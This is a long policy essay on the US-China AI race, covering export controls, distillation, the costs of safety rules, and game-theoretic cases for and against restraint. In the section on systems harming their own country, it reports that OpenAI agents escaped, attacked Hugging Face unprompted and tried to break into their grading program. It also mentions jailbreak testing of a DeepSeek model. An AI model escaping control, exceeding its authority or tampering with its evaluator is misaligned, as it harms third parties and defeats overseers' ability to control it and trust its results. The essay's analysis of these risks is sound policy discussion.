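Much of China's compute comes from American chips, and 80,000 Hours reports that they will supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a kind normally used for games and design, which fall just below the limits in the export rules. Washington also allowed them to buy the more powerful H200, but Beijing told them to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. The largest source is rented chips in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to the rented servers over the internet could have taken months.

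Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. The upper end of the range in a 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is more than five times the lower end. But export controls can work when governments enforce them. Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In late 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases as a result.

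If China lost two-thirds of its compute, the American compute advantage would triple, adding about five months to the American lead. The United States could then halve its own compute, which would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, and still be further ahead than before. In practice, nobody can remove chips that are already in China, so the benefit would be smaller and would arrive slowly. If China instead doubled its compute and the United States halved its own, the American lead would disappear unless copying also became less valuable.

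Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to fill the gap soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that they cannot produce enough chips to matter by 2027, because they lack the machines that make the most advanced ones. They also lack memory, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used memory made in China. DeepSeek is still adapting its software to Huawei's chips. A one-year slowdown would give China little time to build its own supply chain, but a five-year one might give it enough.

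### What would overturn the result?

The case for slowing down would be weakest if it turned out that Chinese companies barely need American models. They would then continue at almost their present speed if the United States slowed down, and American companies could delay for closer to seven months than 13 without losing their lead.

Xu argued that large Chinese technology companies depend on distillation much less than start-ups do, although he wrote before Anthropic accused Alibaba, one of the largest, of running the biggest distillation campaign. ByteDance is one test of how much copying helps. If it respects its founder's ban on distillation and its models still keep pace with those of companies that distil, the value of copying must be well below 6.5 months.

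The American companies' new defences are another test of IFP's view. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning, and early evidence from Anthropic suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data. If that lasts and IFP is right, Chinese models should fall several months further behind during 2027. The wider gap reported in November fits this prediction, but the limits on rented chips came at almost the same time, so nobody can yet tell whether the defences or the limits caused it.

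The defences may also fail. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A company can hide its model's reasoning but not the code the model writes for a customer. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. If Chinese models kept pace because the copying continued, their progress would not show how well they would do without it.

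A large hidden supply of Chinese compute would also overturn the result, since each unnoticed doubling would shorten the lead by 3.25 months. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. A government that intended to use up part of its lead would need such monitoring to know how much was left.

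Reaching an important capability first could also be direct evidence of Chinese models' independence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest in July 2026, when it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard run by Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. But the best American models remained ahead on many broader measures, and the White House accused Moonshot of distilling one of those models.

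## What is the case for competing without restraint?

Supporters of unilateral competition argue that a democracy that slows down alone hands power to its rival and gets nothing reliable in return. This is a good reason to reject a long one-sided halt, but a much weaker reason to reject safety testing, which would probably shorten the United States' lead by a few days, or by about a month on pessimistic assumptions. Most American officials who make this argument also accept some limits on AI.

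### Who wants to compete, and on what terms

In the preamble to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Under the plan, federal agencies were to find and repeal regulations that could hinder AI, including environmental laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025). The plan's goals were not binding, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), but Trump signed related executive orders the same day.

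Trump took the same position in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, adding that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but did not name any. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings "a hoax" a day later, on a phone call with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. Huang also considers the risks overblown, and his company sells most of the chips AI developers buy.

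House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government regulates AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium and a transnational regulator, but said he wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers. He also said companies should slow down if they wanted to (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, likewise told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

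This position is hard to reconcile with the fear of China. If all the leading American companies voluntarily slowed down by six months, China would gain as much ground as it would if a law required the same slowdown. Competition with China therefore gives Johnson and Sacks no reason to prefer the voluntary version, though they may have others, such as distrust of regulators.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the AI race on 8 September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. A week later he urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability for what they build (FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Liability is a form of restraint, because a company that must pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to test the model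 and perhaps hold it back. At the same hearing Bessent said the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. That rate could be slower than the fastest one possible.

Senator Tom Cotton requested an investigation into foreign influence on the data-centre debate. The investigation would not in itself speed up AI development or remove a safety rule. Rosen goes further, treating criticism of data centres as an attack on infrastructure that is "critical to winning the technology race".

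Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI partly for safety reasons. Its *2028* (2026) argues that a close race would push developers to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The company hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave time for testing and regulation. Its three policy requests are tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports. None of these is a safety rule for American companies, but the following month Amodei called for binding audits, and in September he called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic therefore shares the administration's aim of staying ahead but does not support competing without restraint.

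### Would a lead bring lasting power?

The first argument for competing is that better AI brings military and economic power. Advanced models could shorten research on chips, medicines and materials, so a lead in AI could produce a lead in other technologies. Anthropic also expects governments to deploy new military capabilities "in weeks, not years". It reports that the Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also fears automated repression. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work.

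In cybersecurity, even a lead of several months in AI gives defenders time to fix software before rivals can attack it, provided they use that time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to help fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have broken into computers through those bugs before anyone fixed them.

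The benefit may not last. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still took control of Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. That monopoly lasted several times longer than most estimates of the current American lead in AI.

AI could be different because models can help build their successors. Anthropic argues that a company with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods and so extend its lead. If this is right, a lead of a few months could grow into one of several years. But since 2023 the gap between American and Chinese models has repeatedly widened and narrowed without growing steadily, although automated research was only beginning for most of that time.

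Anthropic also warns against calling the competition a race, because that suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Trump and Bessent talk as if there were a finish line. If there isn't, a country that loses a month of its lead can make it up later, and its government can weigh what it gained from the delay against the lost month.

The country that invents a technology is not always the one that benefits most from it. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States became the leading industrial power around 1900 because it spread machine tools and engineering skills across its whole economy, although Germany was ahead in the newer chemical industry. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks China is planning something similar with AI, accepting models that are one or two years behind while trying to be first to put AI into factories, robots and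 weapons. Anthropic agrees that faster adoption could make up for weaker models. A government worried about this would pay more attention to how quickly businesses and public services adopt AI than to whether the next model appears a month sooner.

Adoption would matter much less if one country suddenly developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because its rival's drones and factory robots might then be of little use. People who expect such a jump have the best reason to worry about losing even a month, but also to fear that the winner will be unable to control what it has built.

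### Does the leader set the rules?

The second argument is that the country with the best AI will decide how everyone uses it. Anthropic thinks elected governments should make that decision. It also points to weaker safety practices in China, where only three of 13 leading AI companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model with a common technique for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If people around the world came to rely on Chinese models like that one, criminals would find it easier to get help.

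But a country can lead in AI without wanting to write rules for it. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). So the United States will accept a narrow rule, but its lead has not produced broader ones. The European Union passed the first comprehensive AI law, though it has neither the best models nor the most chips.

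Price may also matter more than quality. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies sell cheap data centres and second-tier models across much of the developing world, giving Beijing influence there even though American models are slightly better.

Anthropic believes that talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. The history of the European missiles gives this some support, since NATO got its treaty after it had deployed weapons it could trade away. But a trailing country may suspect that an agreement would keep it behind. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (quoted by Qi).

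### The prisoner's dilemma

The third argument is that a democracy cannot trust a rival's promise to slow down. Game theorists, who study how people choose when the result depends on what others do, call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first.

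| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains its companies, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point in both cases, so the United States should race whatever it expects China to do. China faces the same payoffs, so it should race too. Each country then gets 1 point, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

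A promise does not solve the problem, because a country that breaks its promise while the other keeps to it gets 4. Inspections could solve it, and they would not have to be perfect. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, after which both countries race and get 1 each. A country that cheats can then expect

4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

while a country that complies gets 3. Cheating pays only if *p* is below one in three. This assumes that inspectors catch the cheat before it has gained an advantage that the other side cannot recover.

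How well this would work for AI depends on what the two countries agreed to limit. Satellites would probably detect well over a third of large new data centres. The claim that China's compliance cannot be checked is therefore too strong for limits on construction, though it is close to true for limits on research.

The Trump administration has started negotiating on easier matters. In November 2026 Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure would verify a slowdown.

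The case for racing also depends on the numbers in the table, which are assumptions. A country that holds back alone gets 0 only if it loses nearly everything by doing so. If the United States slowed down briefly, it would probably still be ahead of China, and it might have avoided a serious accident. If that result were worth 2, restraint would be the better choice even if China raced, because racing would get the United States only 1. If a country halted for five years while its rival kept going, 0 might be about right. The table also has only two choices, whereas a government can choose anything from a week of testing to a complete ban.

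### Are open societies easier to delay?

The fourth argument is the most closely connected to hostile influence. A foreign state could secretly help opponents of an American data centre to use hearings, petitions and lawsuits. Americans have no comparable way to delay a project in China, where, as Bloomberg notes, many new data centres are going up in thinly populated parts of the north and north-west. According to this argument, a democracy that also restrains itself adds a voluntary delay to those its rival can already cause.

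The United States is more open to foreign influence than China, but there is little evidence that China has used this to delay American AI much. China's political system keeps foreigners out of its planning decisions, but its companies still need foreign chips, so the United States can use its control of advanced chips to delay China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American export controls have almost certainly slowed Chinese AI more than Chinese propaganda has slowed American AI.

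Even if open procedures are a weakness, most safety rules don't make it worse. A town council can refuse to rezone land, but it has no say in whether a company tests its model for dangerous capabilities. The risk depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If any citizen could sue to stop a company from training a model, a foreign state could pay for the lawsuits. Outsiders have far less opportunity to interfere when an approved auditor checks the model in private by a fixed deadline. FDD, which takes the Chinese campaign seriously, recommends sanctions on the contractors who run such operations and the officials who hire them. Sanctions would not require the United States to develop AI any faster.

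### What do safety rules cost?

The easiest way to assess the objection that safety rules would make democracies lose the AI race is to ask what particular rules would cost. In 2025 Alexander looked at the main American proposals, including laws in California and New York. They would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

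He began with two nonprofits that already test models, METR and Apollo Research, and guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add between 0.03% and 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for rules that safety advocates might want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

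His arithmetic is correct. If the United States starts with ten times as much computing power as China and its training costs rise by 2%, it can train a model 9.8 times as large as China's instead of ten times as large.

But the estimate of $25 billion or more for a single training run looks far too high. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research computing in 2024, and the final training runs of the models it released were a small part of that. A lower training cost makes the tests more expensive relative to training. The last row of the table assumes a $1 billion run but keeps the cost of the tests at $250 million, which is 1% of Alexander's $25 billion. The final column uses the earlier estimate that each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months.

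| Assumption | Added cost | US advantage, starting from tenfold | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, $25 billion run | 0.1% | 9.99-fold | 3 hours |
| Tests, staff time and delay | 1% | 9.9-fold | 1.4 days |
| The same, plus stricter later rules | 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 days |
| $250 million in costs, $1 billion run | 25% | 8-fold | 1 month |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since staff time and complexity would burden a smaller project less. Even so, the United States would keep most of its lead. The rules are also close to the independent auditors and transparency that Johnson says he wants.

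The delay from testing could hurt a company more than the expense of the tests. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and uses each one to help build the next. If it had to spend a month testing each model before its own engineers could use it, the cycle would take five months, and the company would lose 2.4 months of progress a year. If a rule required the month of testing only before public release, the company would lose almost no progress, but the rule would not protect against accidents inside the company.

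Other rules affect the people who use AI more than those who build it. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required organisations using AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to assess the system for discrimination every year and allow appeals. Alexander thinks such rules could slow adoption by small businesses, which are less able than OpenAI to pay for the paperwork. If China's plan is to win through adoption, these rules deserve more attention than tests of frontier models from people worried about competition. His comparison leaves out the protection these rules give people against unfair decisions.

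Selling chips to China could reduce the American lead far more than any of these rules. Alexander cites IFP projections for 2026, in which the United States adds ten times as much computing power as China if smuggling continues, but only about twice as much if it allows direct sales of advanced chips. If the overall American advantage in computing power eventually fell from tenfold to twofold, the lead would shrink by about seven and a half months. Yet Alexander describes Sacks, who strongly opposes safety regulation, as instrumental in efforts to dismantle the export controls, and Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. It is difficult to defend those sales while arguing that three days of testing would set the United States back too far.

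Safety rules might even help the American side. California's law requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, which could make spying harder. Alexander also argues that a small accident could cause a panic and much harsher regulation, so modest rules that halved the chance of an accident would probably be worth a 1% increase in training costs. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether the proposed tests would reduce the chance by that much.

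### Europe's version

European governments have used a similar argument to delay rules they had already passed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. That same year Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report on European competitiveness that regulation was holding back the continent's technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The European Commission proposed a delay that November as part of a package to simplify digital rules. It also did so because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

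The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date covers AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The same law also added restraints, with bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

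Europe has no lead in frontier AI to protect, so its argument is about catching up, and its companies complain about American as well as Chinese competitors. The delay left in place the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Most of the benefit should therefore go to businesses that sell or use AI for decisions about people, while applicants must wait another 16 months for protection from faulty systems. It is still unknown whether European businesses will adopt AI faster as a result, and some may have been waiting for the missing standards rather than for relief from the rules.

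## What is the case for restraint while rivals carry on?

An AI system that its developer cannot control can harm the developer's own country, so a democracy may gain from slowing down even if its rivals do not. It would gain more if they slowed down too, but whether it can count on them to do so depends partly on trust, which hostile interference damages. Some defenders of restraint want to extend the American lead over China, while others think it is a mistake to treat AI development as a race.

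### Three positions on slowing down

Dario Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but only as far as their lead allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the same ongoing access as employees, so they could check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may need an exemption from competition law, because companies that agree to slow down together resemble a cartel.

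According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also backs tighter controls on China: limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require audits and set "speed limits" to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

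Some critics distrust Anthropic as an advocate of restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A law enforced from outside the industry would answer much of that objection. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example by staying in front pushes its competitors to go faster.

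The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for less now but would eventually need more cooperation. It says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to The Decoder, its signatories argue that no company or country can slow things down alone. The US government can already delay particular products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The signatories instead want a way to slow the whole frontier at once.

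The Institute for Progress is less sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining how much automation of AI research is dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to getting their existing AI into wider use.

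Some legal scholars reject the premise that democracies must win a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, accept that an American lead is worth having but think the government should weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for medicines or cars. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, instead accepts the goal of those who want to race, national security, and asks whether removing safety rules would achieve it.

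### When a system harms its own country

The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei says the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't present this as a calculated forecast. The incident shows that an American company's loss of control can hurt other Americans before it hurts China.

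American restraint could reduce the total risk of disaster, even though it would not prevent a Chinese system from escaping. If each country has a 10% chance of building a system that causes a disaster in both, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If the United States halves its own risk by slowing down, the total falls to 14.5%. If both countries halve their risks, it falls to just under 10%. In this example, slowing down alone brings almost half the benefit of slowing down together.

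This example assumes that the two risks are independent and that China does not respond by taking more chances, which it might do if it saw an opportunity to overtake. But Chinese companies that depend on American models would reach dangerous capabilities later if the Americans slowed down, giving everyone more time.

Extra time is only useful if developers can learn something from it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have studied how to prevent this. He believes researchers can now do this work, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

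Most estimates put the American lead at four to nine months. If Amodei needs a year or two but will not give up the lead, he needs export controls to lengthen it, or China to slow down as well. President Trump gave a longer estimate in September, telling reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the same remarks he refused to slow AI development, but a country with a lead that long could do so more easily than one only a few months ahead.

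In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing both a Chinese lead and a loss of control. If AI becomes so powerful that factories, energy and alliances hardly matter, Bauschard asks, why assume the United States would still control it? The two fears are compatible, since AI could be strong enough to help a dictator's army and still obey orders. But people who think the winner will dominate the world are assuming very powerful AI, so they need a reason to think the winner could control it.

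### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. According to Abiri, this belief assumes that faster development brings a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation considerably, and that the lead makes the country more secure despite the missing safeguards.

On the first point, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is weak evidence, because scores also converge when tests become too easy. Arbel and Tokson give a better example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

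Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies spread slowly. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips for decades, because the knowledge is hard to separate from the factories and their workers. AI depends on those chips, so a lead in computing power could last even if each new method leaks within months. That is a good reason to protect the chip supply, but not to drop safety tests, which have little effect on that supply.

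Abiri also argues that good rules can speed innovation up, as when environmental standards helped create a market for electric cars. But a safety test only adds a step before release and doesn't create demand for a new product the way an emissions limit does. A research review that Abiri cites supports a more modest claim, that environmental rules generally have little effect on competitiveness. This agrees with the earlier estimate that testing would shorten the US lead by a few days, or by a month on pessimistic assumptions.

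Abiri expects deregulation to weaken national security in stages. It would first make cyberattacks and propaganda easier, then help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually lead countries to use systems they cannot control. Abiri goes too far in claiming that only regulation can meaningfully reduce the danger from cyberattacks and propaganda. OpenAI and X both removed the accounts behind the data-centre posts, and neither did so because of an AI safety law.

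The argument about biological weapons is stronger. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, and these checks work whether the customer had help from an American or a Chinese AI model. A government that abandoned these checks to save money or time would make its own citizens less safe, whatever China did.

Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has openly taken the opposite view, writing of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that systems may pursue goals other than their users'. Arbel and Tokson reply that a race pushes commanders to hand decisions to AI systems before they are reliable, because human judgement is too slow. Hegseth may still be right about some weapons. A drone that must react to an incoming missile in seconds cannot wait for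 human approval, and a country without such drones could lose soldiers. But this reasoning does not extend to systems that could attack the wrong country or damage their owner's networks.

### Could a race start a war?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing may not protect the United States from being overtaken, and that it increases the risks of war and of losing control of AI.

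Competition between rivals contributes to more than one of these risks. Developers who fear that a rival is about to overtake them have a reason to test less, which makes a loss of control more likely. Armed forces have a reason to automate more decisions, which leaves leaders less time to stop a crisis. Governments can't count an enemy's AI capabilities the way they count its missiles, so two countries may both expect to win a war. AI might also help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues note that some experts think simple countermeasures would prevent this, but even a mistaken fear of being found could make leaders quicker to attack.

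Whether racing is worth the extra danger depends on how bad it would be for China to overtake the United States. Suppose racing lowers the chance of that from 20% to 10%, but raises the combined chance of a major war or an AI catastrophe by three percentage points. Racing then makes sense only if being overtaken is at least 30% as bad as such a war or catastrophe. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would mean the end of democracy could accept that risk, while someone who thinks it would mean lost sales and influence should refuse it. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain.

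Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to win such a race could prompt China to join it. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive preparations as a threat and responds with more of its own.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose a way to reduce the risk of war without slowing AI down. They use "restraint" to mean a commitment by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They say this would be in America's interest, because a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

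A simple promise would not be enough, so Patell and Guest look for ways to make it believable. One is the costly signal, an action a country would be unlikely to take unless it were sincere. The other is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes it very difficult or impossible to break the promise. Their options include instructions in AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changes to the rules on who may start a war.

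Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. A government that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about a loss that seems large today. Its leaders could also be replaced, or come to want more as they became able to take it. Public promises are especially weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking one to an adversary if they thought the United States would benefit. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail if China were certain that the United States was about to gain such power and meant to use it.

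Uncertainty makes the task easier. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI could give any country such power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these put the danger to China's survival at 10%. If American commitments lowered the 40% to 20%, the danger would fall to 5%, which might be low enough that Chinese leaders would rather wait than go to war.

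The proposal shows that countries could reduce the risk of a preventive war without slowing AI development. But its promises are least convincing when one country is far ahead, which is when they matter most. That is a problem for Amodei's plan, because tighter chip controls could widen the American lead and give China more reason to fear it. Patell and Guest cite some researchers who think preventive war over AI is likely and others who think it is improbable.

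### A game in which trust matters

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country did best by racing while the other held back. That assumption may be wrong if racing can lead to disaster for the winner. The table below lowers the lone racer's result from 4 to 2 and leaves everything else unchanged. The American result is again listed first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
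| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. If China restrains its companies, the United States now gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

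Let *q* be the probability that China restrains itself. The United States can then expect

restraint: 3*q*

racing: 2*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*

Restraint is better when 3*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, which means when *q* is above 50%.

| Chance that China restrains itself | Expected result of restraint | Expected result of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

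Now suppose Americans discover a Chinese influence campaign and their trust in China falls from 60% to 40%. Racing becomes the better choice, even if nobody read the posts and AI is as dangerous as before. This is the most direct way hostile interference could give a democracy a reason to drop restraint.

To justify such a large fall in trust under Bayes' rule, the campaign would have to be 2.25 times as likely to come from a government that would race as from one that would hold back. The data-centre posts probably do not meet that standard, since a contractor may have produced them without instruction from China's leaders. The Soviet record also suggests that propaganda is a poor guide to whether a country will keep an agreement, since Moscow destroyed its missiles under the 1987 treaty but broke the ban on biological weapons.

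Exaggerations such as Stewart's claim about 200,000 accounts can lower trust too. Chinese leaders also have to decide how far to trust the United States, and an American president who says he will never slow down makes racing look safer to them.

A government can make restraint depend less on trust by limiting what it would lose if the other side raced. If the United States slowed down only as far as its lead allowed and watched Chinese progress closely, its payoff when China raced might be 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint would then be better whenever *q* was above one in three, so it would still be better if trust fell to 40%.

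The real situation is a stag hunt if the lone racer's result is below 3 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is above 3. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a more detailed model built by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four cases, both countries would like to pause but each fears that the other will not, much as in the stag hunt. In another, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei assumes this case in his essay, according to the article. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not.

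### What competitors reply about cheating

Supporters of competition can answer that the United States does not know China's payoffs. Chinese leaders might value a lone victory at 4 even if Americans value it at 2. They could agree to hold back, wait until the United States had slowed down, and then race in secret. Trust of 60% would not protect the United States if that trust were mistaken. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning is what matters.

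Verification is the hardest part of the problem. Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. He models the third, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, on the arms talks of the 1970s. But those talks limited missiles, which satellites could count, and satellites cannot see what a data centre is computing. The New Indian Express prefers the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests.

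Even inspectors inside a company would need to know what to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the AI frontier. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but Amodei concedes that companies might game it.

These are strong objections to a treaty that limits the pace of AI development now. They matter less to a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead, because it would not rely on a Chinese promise. The United States would only need to know how quickly China was catching up, and it could speed up again if the gap became too small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI. The remaining danger is that American intelligence notices a secret Chinese advance too late, so the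 government should not use up its whole lead.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to slow down. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The countries would also set up a channel for handling AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry said it respected the American wording, but it did not adopt the new term.

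The announcement left most practical questions open. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, noted that the channel had no starting date and that the governments had not said what information they would share. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, reported that they also had not said which incidents would count or which agencies would run the channel. It added that before the summit Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked to Chinese officials about uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Both countries have good reason to cooperate on those dangers, because either could be the victim.

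At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi added the principle on human involvement in military decisions, but they set no limit on AI development and created no way to verify compliance with one. Bessent still spoke of the incident channel as something he expected the countries to set up.

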